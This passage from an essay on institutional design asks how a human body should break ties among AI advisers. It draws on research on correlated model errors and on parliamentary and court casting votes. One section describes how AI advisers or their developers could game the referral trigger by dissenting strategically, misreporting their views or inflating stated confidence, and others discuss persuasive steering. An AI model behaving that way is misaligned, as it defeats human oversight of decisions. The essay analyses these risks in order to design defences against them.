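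The commission could also tell the body that the advisers failed to reach a clear answer, without revealing what they recommended. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested a similar choice in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Participants had to say whether each photograph contained an animal, which could be distant or camouflaged. The AI had deferred to people on all 80 photographs, but the participants did not know this.

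Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the AI had deferred, 20 with only the AI's prediction, and 20 with both the message and the prediction. People were significantly more accurate when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. Pesenti and colleagues describe the harm from showing the prediction as anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see.

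This result is limited because Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 photographs so that the AI's predictions were right half the time, no better than chance. The study shows that people can do worse when they see worthless advice, but it can't show that they should ignore advice that is somewhat better than chance. In the example above, the majority was right on 61% of splits. If the body knew how the majority had voted, it might do better by following that vote, but then there would be little point in asking the body.

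Telling people about a referral can also cause errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) describes a study of clinicians working with an AI system that withheld some of its predictions. Withholding them partly offset the harm that wrong predictions did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, meaning they missed something that was there. They may have taken the abstention as a sign that nothing was wrong, although the finding alone doesn't establish this.

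These results don't necessarily conflict. Bondi and colleagues measured overall accuracy on photographs, and people can become more accurate overall while making more of one kind of mistake. Commission members may treat a referral as a warning about the plan and vote to wait. The referral should state that the advisers reached no clear answer and that this is not evidence for either option. It could also state which trigger the panel met, since low confidence and firm disagreement call for different kinds of investigation.

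Showing the advisers' arguments is the most informative option and the hardest to reconcile with an unassisted decision. It also creates a problem that the philosopher Alvin Goldman discusses in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), which is how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about a subject the novice doesn't understand. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, assessments of the experts' qualifications, their interests and biases, and their track records.

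A novice may be unable to check the premises of a technical argument. Goldman suggests that the novice can still get some evidence from how experts debate, for example if one repeatedly answers objections that the other cannot. Such evidence seems less useful with language models, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection, so a persuasive answer may show only that the adviser writes well.

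Counting opinions has limits too. Goldman points out that if a guru's followers repeat whatever the guru says, their agreement adds no support for the guru's opinion. Additional experts count only if they reach their views somewhat independently. Two AI advisers trained on similar data might therefore provide little more support than one, so the body should not assume that a two-to-one split strongly favours the majority.

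The advisers' qualifications and interests are easier for outsiders to investigate. The commission could look at independent tests of each adviser or find out whether its developer would profit from building the ships. But a good score on engineering questions is weak evidence of good judgement in population ethics, and an adviser whose developer would profit could still be right.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. In the same way, the body could use the advisers' old forecasts to compare their estimates of danger, but not their views on population ethics.

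Ordinary people can, however, assess some moral premises more directly than technical ones. They may be unable to check an orbital calculation, but they can think about whether adding a barely happy life makes the world better. This makes the advisers' moral arguments more useful to the body, but it also gives the advisers a chance to steer it. In the study by Shi and colleagues, groups that saw an AI's suggested answers and reasons were less likely to catch its mistakes, which suggests that steering is a risk even on questions with right answers.

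One compromise is to let human advocates argue for each option. The commission would tell them which options to defend but would not show them the advisers' briefs. Members of the body would write down their first answers before hearing the advocates, so the commission could later see how much the debate changed their minds. This keeps the discussion human, but the advocates might miss an important argument that an AI adviser had found.

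The commission could make an exception for facts that people can verify. If an adviser has found a flaw in the charter's legal text, a human lawyer can read the clause and explain it to the body, which then doesn't have to trust the adviser. Nobody can check an AI's moral argument in quite the same way, because a person who finds it convincing may be responding to a good reason or to skilful persuasion. The commission therefore has a stronger case for passing on the advisers' factual discoveries than their moral arguments, although a body that receives either is no longer strictly unassisted.

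## What if the advisers agree and are wrong, or game the trigger?

An unassisted tiebreak can catch one adviser's error, but not an error that all of them share. If all three of the space settlement commission's advisers make the same mistake, or all steer the commission the same way, the question never reaches the twelve people.

### Adding shared errors to the calculation

The earlier calculation for two advisers assumed that they make errors independently. *Error correlation*, written *r*, is the degree to which advisers are wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always wrong together. If each adviser is right with probability *p* on yes-or-no questions, then

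- both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)² + *rp*(1 − *p*)
- they split with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

If two advisers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of questions and are both wrong on 1%. If their errors are correlated with *r* = 0.7, they disagree on only 5.4% and are both wrong on 7.3%. Each adviser is wrong on 10% of questions, so nearly three-quarters of its errors never reach the body. Even a body that never made a mistake could raise accuracy only to 92.7%, compared with 99% if the errors were independent.

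This makes a low referral rate hard to interpret. Two independent advisers who are each right 97.2% of the time would also disagree on 5.4% of questions, but they would both be wrong on fewer than one in a thousand. A commission that only counted its referrals couldn't tell this panel from the one whose errors go unnoticed on 7.3% of questions.

### Does separate development prevent shared errors?

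Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority output. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work and ran every program on the same million random test cases.

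The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. Programmers at different universities also made some of the same mistakes. In one case, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers.

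Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Their result came from one small program written mostly by people with little professional experience, so they concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They tested 48 programs, written in three programming languages by models from several developers. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them. A few failures came from ambiguous instructions about how to compare angles. The commission's advisers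 also all receive the same question, so one careless phrase could mislead all three.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for groups of three that followed the majority. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting was good at cancelling out one program's unusual faults, but some groups of three still failed on 419 tests because their members shared a fault.

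Language models show a similar pattern when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. On a dataset covering 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even when they came from different developers. An institution that picks the three most accurate models may therefore get three that tend to make the same mistakes.

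These percentages leave out questions on which only one model was wrong, so they are not values of *r*. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured *r* directly, averaging over four mathematics tests and one science test. The last two columns of this table apply the results to two advisers who are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions.

| Source of the two answers | Error correlation | Questions on which they split | Questions on which both are wrong |
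|---|---|---|---|
| Independent advisers, for comparison | 0 | 18.0% | 1.0% |
| Models from different developers | 0.47 | 9.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen models of different sizes | 0.52 | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| The same model, asked repeatedly | 0.68 | 5.8% | 7.1% |

A correlation of 0.7 is thus about what an institution would get by asking one model twice. Models from different developers were less correlated, but still much closer to one model asked twice than to independent advisers. The correlation could be higher or lower on moral questions.

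Forecasting matters more directly for the charter, because the case for leaving now depends on the chance of a catastrophe. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' forecast errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three act as a single forecaster with some noise.

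That figure probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Both models' errors are measured against the same outcome, which creates correlation by itself. If half the events happened, two people who picked independent random numbers between 40% and 60% would have errors correlated at about 0.99. So 0.77 isn't a suitable value for *r* in the formulas above. More worryingly, all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If the commission's advisers all overestimated the danger of waiting, they could unanimously recommend leaving too soon.

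### The shared-error floor

Adding advisers reduces the chance that all of them are wrong, but that chance falls much more slowly when their errors are correlated. Liu calls the share of questions on which the whole panel gives the same wrong answer the *shared-error floor*. No rule based on agreement can find these errors, because they look exactly like agreement on the right answer.

Liu derives a formula for the floor. Let *a* be the advisers' average accuracy, *n* the number of advisers and *s* the chance that an adviser who is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. With *k* = 1/*r* − 1, the floor is

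*s*ⁿ × ∏ [(1 − *a*)*k* + *j*]/(*k* + *j*), for *j* from 0 to *n* − 1.

The product is the chance that every adviser is wrong, and *s*ⁿ is the chance that they all then choose the same wrong answer. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *s* is 1. For two advisers who are each right 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.7, the formula again gives 7.3%. A third adviser lowers this only to 6.1%, and a panel of ten would still all be wrong on 3.8% of questions. If the ten were independent, they would all be wrong on one question in ten billion.

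The floor varied widely by subject. Liu's four models, each from a different developer, were unanimous on 85% of 500 mathematics problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. They were unanimous on only 13% of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 77% of those answers were right.

The science figure rests on only 26 unanimous answers, of which the grader marked six wrong. Liu found that two of the six were correct but in an unexpected format, and counting them as right raises the accuracy to 85%. However, the models also agreed on wrong answers in a larger test of general knowledge. They were unanimous on 48% of its 1,000 questions, which had up to ten options each, and 70% of those unanimous answers were right.

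The four real science errors came from habits the models shared. In one, every model gave the energy of a chemical reaction per mole, as textbooks usually do, although the answer key gave it per gram. The advisers could make the same kind of mistake on a moral question if they all relied on a standard assumption that didn't fit the case. For example, all three might count a future person's welfare in the way most common in the philosophical literature, when the charter's drafters meant something else.

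Liu estimates that a few hundred questions with known answers are enough to measure the floor in a subject. The commission could do this for engineering or forecasting, but not for population ethics.

### Do models converge on moral questions?

Nobody can calculate how correlated the models' errors are on moral questions without assuming which answers are right. Researchers can measure only whether models' answers are more alike than people's, and agreement doesn't prove error, since five models may all condemn slavery because it is wrong.

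The models' reasons do seem unusually similar. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), people and models judged moral scenarios and then selected the reasons for their judgements. The most advanced models' reasons were more similar to one another than people's were. The overlap between people's reasons and models' reasons was much lower, even when both reached the same verdict. It was lowest for principles of duty, at 0.235 on a scale where 1 means both selected exactly the same principles.

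Russo (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models matched the spread of human judgements only where people largely agreed, and did much worse as disagreement grew. Their explanations also drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. An institution's AI advisers might therefore be least reliable about the range of human opinion on contested questions, where the institution most needs to know it.

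Other evidence suggests that models' values differ. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models a questionnaire based on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory that moral judgements rest on several concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models relied on different concerns from one another and from a representative sample of people, and the differences grew as models became more capable. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) also describes earlier tests that found model-specific patterns of values, but it warns that models may promote some values at the expense of others.

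These findings are compatible, because models that prioritize different values can still reach the same verdict. The five models in Madur's study gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios. The verdicts matter more than the reasons for an unassisted tiebreak, because the trigger counts only recommendations. Two advisers might recommend approval because it would allow as many people as possible to exist, and the third because it would protect those already alive. The commission would record three votes for approval without learning that the advisers' reasons differed, which could matter greatly once the ships had left.

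So current models seem diverse enough to disagree on some moral questions, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among independent thinkers. Nobody has shown how much weaker. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems with several AI agents, suggests treating unanimity on ambiguous or novel questions as a possible warning sign, and the charter is both ambiguous and novel.

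### What the trigger rewards

A published trigger also lets anyone who influences the advisers' answers work out how to make them disagree and cause a referral, or agree and avoid one. That could be a developer who adjusts a model, an official who chooses the panel, or a model that has learned during training to give whatever answers get its recommendations adopted.

Suppose two advisers recommend approving the charter and the developer of the third wants to delay it. Under a unanimity rule, the charter passes if the third adviser agrees. If it dissents, the twelve people decide. If they are 60% likely to vote for delay, one dissent raises the chance of delay from zero to 60%. The dissenter doesn't need a good argument, because under the strict form of the rule the twelve people never read it.

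A unanimity rule therefore lets any adviser refer any question without penalty. An adviser that always dissented would send all of the commission's questions to the body, and the rule would then save no human time. Even an honest adviser has a reason to misreport its view. If it thinks approval is slightly better but trusts the twelve people's judgment more than its own, it can recommend waiting so that they decide.

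Under a two-of-three rule, the same votes approve the charter immediately, and the third adviser cannot stop it. The danger now comes from a developer who wants the charter approved without the question going to people. If that developer controls one adviser, it needs only one of the other two to agree.

On a yes-or-no question, a rule that makes it harder to force a referral also makes it easier to prevent one. If all five advisers must agree, one dissenter can force a referral, and preventing one takes five matching answers. If only four of the five must agree, forcing a referral takes two dissenters, and preventing one takes four matching answers. In general, if *m* of *n* advisers must agree, *n* − *m* + 1 dissenters can force a referral and *m* matching answers can prevent one.

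As with the confidence thresholds, the commission could set a different bar for each answer, requiring unanimity to approve the charter but only two votes to wait. One adviser could then stop the panel from approving the charter but couldn't make the commission wait, because the twelve people would still decide.

The institution can also weaken its panel without anyone trying to cheat. If it replaces advisers whose dissents cause many referrals, it will gradually end up with advisers that agree with one another. Referrals will fall, and the institution may conclude that its advisers are improving.

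### Near-copies, confidence and wording

Adding near-copies of one adviser can change the result under a rule that doesn't require unanimity. Suppose one adviser recommends approving the charter, two recommend waiting, and the commission requires a two-thirds majority. Waiting wins, but if an official adds two near-copies of the first adviser, the vote becomes three to two for approval. Neither answer has two-thirds, so the question goes to the body. Under a simple-majority rule, approval would have won.

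Near-copies can't override a dissenter under a unanimity rule, but they make agreement look more impressive than it is. Advisers from different companies aren't necessarily independent. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An institution can look for near-copies by comparing advisers' wrong answers on test questions, and count those whose wrong answers almost always match as one adviser.

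A confidence trigger is easy to manipulate because the adviser supplies the number. Suppose the threshold is 95% and the commission averages its advisers' confidence. If all three honestly report 93%, the question goes to the body. If one reports 99% instead, the average reaches 95% and the question does not go to the body. Applying the threshold to each adviser separately prevents this, but then any adviser can force a referral by reporting 94%.

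The standard remedy is to score stated confidence against known outcomes. If an adviser's true chance of being right is *t* and it states *c*, the average squared gap between its stated confidence and the result is (*c* − *t*)² larger than if it had stated *t*. Stating the true chance therefore gives the best expected score, but a small exaggeration barely worsens it. An adviser that states 99% when its true chance is 93% adds only 0.0036 to the average squared gap. The commission would need many questions with known answers to detect this.

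Whoever writes the question may have more influence than any one adviser. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), models asked to follow a single moral theory, such as utilitarianism, still gave significantly inconsistent judgements across slightly different versions of the same scenario. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), the moral emphasis of a scenario's wording affected models' judgements differently across languages.

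Setting the wording in advance doesn't help if whoever sets it has already tried several versions and picked one on which the advisers agree. The commission could ask a supporter and an opponent of the charter to each write a version, and accept the panel's answer only if it is the same for both. This would increase referrals, since each extra version gives the advisers another chance to disagree.

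### Sealed answers and varied developers

Sealing each adviser's answer until all have replied stops the advisers from deferring to one another, but it doesn't correct errors they already share. Liu's models never saw one another's work and were still unanimously wrong on some questions.

Using models from several developers also helps, though less than one might hope. In the table above, replacing a second run of the same model with a model from another developer reduced shared errors from 7.1% to 5.2%. Switching to a different model from the same family achieved most of that reduction.

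An institution could choose its advisers by how differently they behave. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried this with 38 models. They took pairs of models and measured how much space a program saved by compressing their answers to open-ended prompts together instead of separately. A large saving means the two texts share many patterns. After adjusting for which characters each model used, they checked how often the same models gave matching wrong answers on ten separate tests.

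On a scale where zero is the rate expected by chance, correlated failure averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning had almost no effect, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. The method is promising because it can be used without knowing the correct answers, so a commission could apply it to answers about population ethics. But even the least similar pairs shared errors more often than chance, and the ten tests measured knowledge and reasoning rather than moral judgement.

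Some diversity may have to come from outside language models. Gradient Institute recommends adding human review and fixed, rule-based checks. For the charter, a conventional engineering simulation could test the advisers' claims about the ships, and experienced human forecasters could estimate the danger separately. In Spiro's study, the combined forecasts of people on the prediction website Metaculus had about half the average squared error of the best model's forecasts, though the people could follow the news while a question was open.

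### A standing dissenter

A commission could also appoint a standing dissenter to argue against whatever the panel agrees on. If the dissenter's objection counted as a vote under a unanimity rule, every question would go to the body, and the panel would serve no purpose. If it didn't count, someone would have to decide whether the objection was strong enough to justify a referral.

The commission might solve this by letting the dissenter send the body only three cases a year on which the advisers agree, so that the dissenter had to pick the most doubtful ones. The dissenter should probably be a person, because an AI system might share the panel's blind spots and choose the wrong cases. But a human dissenter would have to read the advisers' arguments and could be steered by them. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement with a panel of AI advisers.

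### Random referral of agreed cases

Under random referral, the institution sends a random sample of agreed cases to the unassisted body, which decides them as if they were ordinary referrals, so nobody has to judge which agreements look suspicious. If the body would reject a share *x* of agreed answers, the chance of finding at least one rejection in *n* random referrals is 1 − (1 − *x*)ⁿ. With a 5% rejection rate, 60 referrals give about a 95% chance of finding at least one, while ten give only a 40% chance. With a 1% rejection rate, a 95% chance requires about 300 referrals.

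That is slow for an institution with few questions. A commission with 23 agreed cases a year would need 13 years to collect 60 if it referred one in five, and the advisers would probably change several times before then. It could get results sooner by giving old questions to both the current panel and the body.

The draw should happen after the advisers answer and before the institution acts, so that random referral also discourages manipulation. Suppose a developer steers the panel on ten questions, the commission refers a fifth of agreed cases, and the body would reject 60% of the steered answers. Each steered answer then has a 12% chance of being drawn and rejected, and the chance that at least one of the ten is drawn and rejected is 72%.

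The body shouldn't know which cases come from the random draw, because people who knew that the advisers had agreed might assume the answer was right. Hiding this makes it harder to explain why a question has been referred, but the notice could say that the case came from either a failure to agree or a random draw.

A rejection shows only that the body and the panel disagree. Suppose both are right on 97.4% of agreed cases and make errors independently. They will disagree on about 5% of these cases, and each will be wrong in half of the disagreements. If the body is less accurate than the panel, it will be wrong in most of them. In the example with a correlation of 0.7, the two advisers' agreed answers are right 92% of the time. A body that was right on 70% of the same questions would reject a third of those answers, but the advisers would be wrong in only about one in six rejections.

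For this reason, a rejection should lead to an investigation rather than automatically replace the panel's answer. The commission could ask a second group of people to decide the case without telling them about the first decision. It could also check for a missing fact or an unclear question. Several rejections on the same subject would be more informative than one, but they could still reflect a bias among the people deciding.

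Acceptance doesn't prove the advice right either, since people may share the advisers' mistakes. Spiro compared human and AI forecasting errors across five subjects and found that, before ChatGPT's release, people tended to be biased on the same subjects as the models. The result is weak because it covers only five subjects, and the pattern disappeared in later questions. Still, it wouldn't be surprising if models trained on human writing had picked up some human errors.

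Random referral also offers little protection for a single irreversible decision. If the commission refers a fifth of its agreed cases, a unanimous recommendation to approve the charter has an 80% chance of not reaching the twelve people. The commission could avoid this by referring every irreversible approval to them, but the rule would then no longer be a tiebreak for those decisions, because people would decide even when the advisers agreed.

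## Which casting-vote rule should the body follow?

The people who settle a split between AI advisers need a rule for deciding. The commission could let its twelve members choose freely or tell them to favour waiting unless they are nearly sure. It also has to decide what happens if they divide six to six. Parliaments and courts often face ties too, and many give one person or body a *casting vote* to break them.

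### Why every tiebreak favours someone

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for every set of votes, even if that result is a tie. It must treat all voters alike. It must also treat both options alike, so that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. And if the result is a tie and one voter moves toward an option, that option must win.

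May's conditions allow ties, but an institution that has to act needs a winner every time. When voters split equally, no rule can pick a winner while treating all voters alike and both options alike.

Two voters are enough to show this. Suppose Ann votes to approve the charter, Ben votes to wait, and the rule picks approval. If they exchange votes, there is still one vote for each option, so a rule that treats voters alike must pick approval again. But both voters have switched sides, so a rule that treats the options alike must now pick waiting. A rule that breaks the tie therefore can't treat both the voters and the options alike. The same argument covers a six-six vote, because each supporter can exchange votes with an opponent.

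The institution therefore has to give something up. If the chair breaks ties, the chair's vote counts for more than the others. If a tie means waiting, six votes out of twelve are enough to wait, but approval needs seven. A coin toss favours nobody, but it leaves the result to chance. An odd number of voters prevents ties between two options only if everyone votes.

### Precedents that favour an option

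The Speaker of the British House of Commons, who chairs its debates, votes only to break a tie and by custom doesn't vote on personal opinion. The custom is called Speaker Denison's rule, after John Evelyn Denison, Speaker from 1857 to 1872. The Parliament of Australia's *The Speaker's vote* lists three principles that have emerged from Speakers' decisions, though those decisions haven't always been consistent. The Speaker should vote for further discussion where possible. Where it isn't possible, the Speaker should not create a majority for a decision that lacks one. On an amendment to a bill, the Speaker should leave the bill as it stands.

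Denison's rule can require a vote in favour. Speaker Scheer of the Canadian House of Commons used his only casting vote to support a motion at second reading, an early stage of debate. The House's *The Decision-Making Process* describes that vote as in keeping with tradition.

The principles can also conflict. On 3 April 2019, British MPs split 310 to 310 on an amendment to set aside time for another round of votes on Brexit options, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Business of the House* (2019). Approving it would have allowed more discussion, but it had no majority. Speaker John Bercow voted against it on the principle that "important decisions should not be taken except by a majority", as quoted in City AM's *Speaker John Bercow delivers casting vote in historic tie*. Leaving things as they were was not neutral either, since Britain was due to leave the European Union nine days later, with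 or without a deal.

Even the count was in some doubt. In Parallel Parliament's copy of the record, *Business of the House Debate* (2019), Bercow told members that one government whip thought, without great certainty, that the government might have had 311 votes. The previous casting vote, in 1993, followed a counting mistake. A member who took part recalled in the same 2019 sitting that the government turned out the next day to have won by one vote. A commission should recount before anyone uses a casting vote.

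For the settlement charter, Denison's rule would usually mean waiting, which leaves things as they are and keeps the question open. But the rule suits a chair who must work with both sides afterwards and can expect the House to return to most questions. The twelve people don't have to stay on good terms with the AI advisers, and they may face a question they can't return to.

The US Supreme Court leaves things as they are in a different way. When the justices divide equally on an appeal, the lower court's judgment stands. *Neil v. Biggers* (1972) explains that the losing party has asked the justices to overturn a judgment, and an equally divided court can't order anything. The result also sets no precedent.

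A recent example concerns St. Isidore of Seville, a Catholic online school in Oklahoma. The state's charter school board agreed to fund it as a charter school, which is a publicly funded school usually run by a private organisation. The Oklahoma Supreme Court ruled the contract unlawful in 2024. Justice Amy Coney Barrett took no part in the appeal to the US Supreme Court, and the other eight justices split four to four. The court's one-sentence decision in *Oklahoma Statewide Charter School Board v. Drummond* (2025) left the state ruling in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Religious Charter Schools Remain Unlawful in Oklahoma After Supreme Court Judgment* (2025) explains that this left open whether charter schools count as part of the government and whether a state may exclude religious ones.

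The question came back within a year, when Ben Gamla, a proposed Jewish charter school, applied to the same board. The board rejected it eight to none, though several members supported the school and voted no only because they felt bound by the earlier rulings (Walsh, *Oklahoma Board Rejects Jewish Charter as Supreme Court Fight Looms*, 2026). In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that Oklahoma could not exclude the school while its lawsuit continued, according to KGOU's *Oklahoma Jewish Charter school secures win in federal court* (2026). Public Radio Tulsa's *How a proposed Oklahoma Jewish charter school could end up* (2026) reports that the school still had no approval by November. With one member absent, the board had fallen short of the five votes it needed. The board is appealing, and the case may return to the Supreme Court.

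A tie that settles only one case allows a better answer later, but it can leave people uncertain for years. The commission also can't copy the rule directly, because it has no lower court. The nearest thing to a lower court's judgment is the panel's two-to-one majority for approval. If that stood whenever the twelve people tied, a six-six vote would launch the ships. The commission should define the status quo as what happens if nobody acts, rather than as the latest opinion it has received.

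### Precedents that favour a person

The US Vice President presides over the Senate and votes only to break a tie, but can vote either way. Vice presidents had broken 309 ties by January 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Tie-breaking votes cast by vice presidents in the Senate*. In July 2025, one of these votes passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a major budget bill that would have failed under Denison's rule. Three Republicans had joined all the Democrats and independents in opposing it, according to Ballotpedia's *Vice President J.D. Vance casts fifth tie-breaking vote* (2025).

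A free casting vote can also stop a question from being reopened. In April 2025, a Senate resolution to block President Trump's global tariffs failed on a 49–49 tie while two of its expected supporters were absent. The Republican leader then moved to stop it from coming back, and Vice President Vance broke a second tie in favor of that motion, according to CNN's *Vice President Vance casts tie-breaking Senate vote*. Senator Tim Kaine, who supported the resolution, thought Vance's vote at least showed the public "who to blame", KEYT reported.

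A free vote makes responsibility clear, but it can be easy to predict. Vance's first seven casting votes all supported the administration's priorities, according to The Daily Signal, so a bill the administration wanted needed only half of the senators who voted. Similarly, a developer who knew that most of the twelve people favoured delay would only have to split the advisers to get a delay. The commission could make this harder by choosing the twelve at random after the advisers have answered.

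The comparison is weaker on accountability. American voters can remove a Vice President, and a later Congress can repeal a law. The settlers have no vote on the twelve people, and nobody can recall the ships.

The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, gives its President a casting vote as well as an ordinary one. In the *South West Africa Cases*, Ethiopia and Liberia challenged South Africa's rule over what is now Namibia. The Court accepted jurisdiction in 1962, but in 1966 the judges divided seven to seven on whether the two countries had any legal right or interest in the dispute. President Sir Percy Spender used his casting vote to reject their claims, so the judgment didn't address the merits of the complaint, as NZPA-Reuter's *'Could Not Exceed Function'* reported at the time.

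When votes are this close, who sits can decide the result. Kattan (2014) examines the long controversy over why Judge Muhammad Zafrulla Khan did not take part in the South West Africa cases. The narrow margin also weakened the ruling's authority. A delegate at AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that discusses international law, took comfort that the judges had divided equally and the President's casting vote had settled the matter.

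The President's casting vote was decisive again in 1996, after the UN General Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges had divided seven to seven on the hardest part. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the winning answer was that such threats or uses would generally be unlawful, but that the Court could not conclude definitively whether they would be lawful in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. A casting vote can therefore go to an answer that leaves part of the question open. The Court could leave it open because it was giving advice, whereas the ships will have to either leave or stay.

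The International Court's rule suits a tie within the twelve better than a split between AI advisers, because the Court's President votes alongside the other judges.

Arbitration, a private alternative to going to court, is closer to the unassisted tiebreak. Under section 21 of the *Arbitration Act 1996*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the parties can appoint an umpire to take over if their arbitrators disagree. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the umpire attends the proceedings and receives the same documents as the arbitrators, but leaves the decisions to them. If the arbitrators cannot agree on a matter, they must immediately give written notice. The umpire then replaces them and decides as a sole arbitrator would.

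A chairman has a smaller role under the *Arbitration Act 1996*. The chairman votes with the other arbitrators, and the chairman's view prevails only if there is no majority. If the parties agree on an even number of arbitrators and don't specify otherwise, the Act requires another to be appointed as chairman. Umpires used to be the standard fallback when two arbitrators disagreed, but according to i-law, the 1996 Act moved away from them, in line with existing market practice.

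The commission could borrow features of the umpire system. The twelve people could follow the case from the beginning, so that a referral would not surprise them, although this would take much more of their time. Someone other than the advisers should also be able to challenge a failure to refer. In arbitration, either party can ask a court to bring in the umpire if the arbitrators don't give notice.

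Other features of the umpire system would be dangerous to copy. The two arbitrators normally choose the umpire, but AI advisers should have no say in who sits on the body. According to i-law, the arbitrators can also act as advocates for the parties that appointed them once the umpire takes over. If AI advisers could act as advocates, the twelve people would hear the persuasive AI arguments that the strict form of the rule keeps from them.

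### Six ways to settle a split

The commission could let the twelve people vote freely, make them favour the reversible option, wait automatically, hold a lottery, order more research, or follow the adviser with the better record. A simple model shows how these rules compare.

In this example, half of the charters that split the advisers are bad. Each of the twelve people is right 60% of the time on good and bad charters alike, and their errors are independent. In a free vote, a coin toss settles any six-six tie. The adviser with the better record is right on 77% of splits, as in the earlier example of unequal advisers. As before, wrongly approving a charter loses 10,000 units and wrongly waiting loses 10. If the chance to launch never returns, wrongly waiting also loses 10,000.

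| Response to a split | Average loss if the commission can approve later | Average loss if the chance never returns | Chance of delay if someone forces a split on a good charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free vote | 1,230 | 2,470 | 25% |
| Approval needs nine of twelve votes | 80 | 3,950 | 77% |
| Automatic waiting | 5 | 5,000 | 100% |
| Lottery | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Follow the adviser with the better record | 1,150 | 2,300 | Depends on who dissents |

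If the commission can approve the charter later, automatic waiting is again by far the best response. Approving loses less on average only if the chance that the charter is good exceeds 10,000/(10,000 + 10), or about 99.9%. Even a unanimous vote of the twelve would raise that chance only from 50% to 99.2%.

The free vote would do better if members took the consequences into account and approved only when nearly certain. The table assumes that they vote only on whether the charter is good.

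Waiting does little harm only if it eventually ends. If each ten-year wait carries a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that destroys the home planetary system, ten waits carry a 4.9% chance. Under a rule that always returns to waiting, this risk keeps accumulating, and the future can be lost without anyone choosing that outcome.

The ranking changes when waiting is itself irreversible. Suppose the ships can leave only while two stars are unusually close, and this won't happen again for a million years. Automatic waiting is then no better than a lottery. Following the better adviser does best in the table, and the free vote does almost as well.

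Sometimes waiting is the only irreversible option. The body can later abandon a plan to store the seeds of a dying plant species, but nobody can recover the species once it is extinct. In that case, a rule that favoured the reversible option would favour storing the seeds, while a rule that always kept the status quo would let the species die.

Between these extremes, the commission can set the required majority according to how harmful each kind of mistake would be. In this model, each extra vote on one side multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A nine-three vote makes the charter about eleven times as likely to be good as bad, and an eight-four vote about five times. Requiring nine votes makes sense if a wrong approval is between about five and eleven times as bad as a wrong wait. Real people share many of their errors, so the commission should probably require a larger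 majority than the model suggests.

A lottery is the least accurate way to settle most splits, but no argument can sway its result. It is easiest to justify when the options are exactly equal rather than on a par.

Following the adviser with the better record scores well in the table because such a record exists in the model, but there is none for population ethics. This rule is also the most vulnerable to steering. If one company's system had the best record, that company would control the result of every split. It could also earn trust with honest forecasts and later use that trust to steer the vote on a moral question whose answer nobody can check.

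More research helps most when the advisers lack a fact or the question is unclear. Suppose both kinds of mistake lose 10,000 units, and ten years of research would raise the body's accuracy from 75% to 85%. The average loss would fall from 2,500 units to 1,500. But if the opportunity to launch disappeared during the research, the body could only wait, at an average loss of 5,000. Research is worthwhile only if the probability of losing that opportunity is below about 29%.

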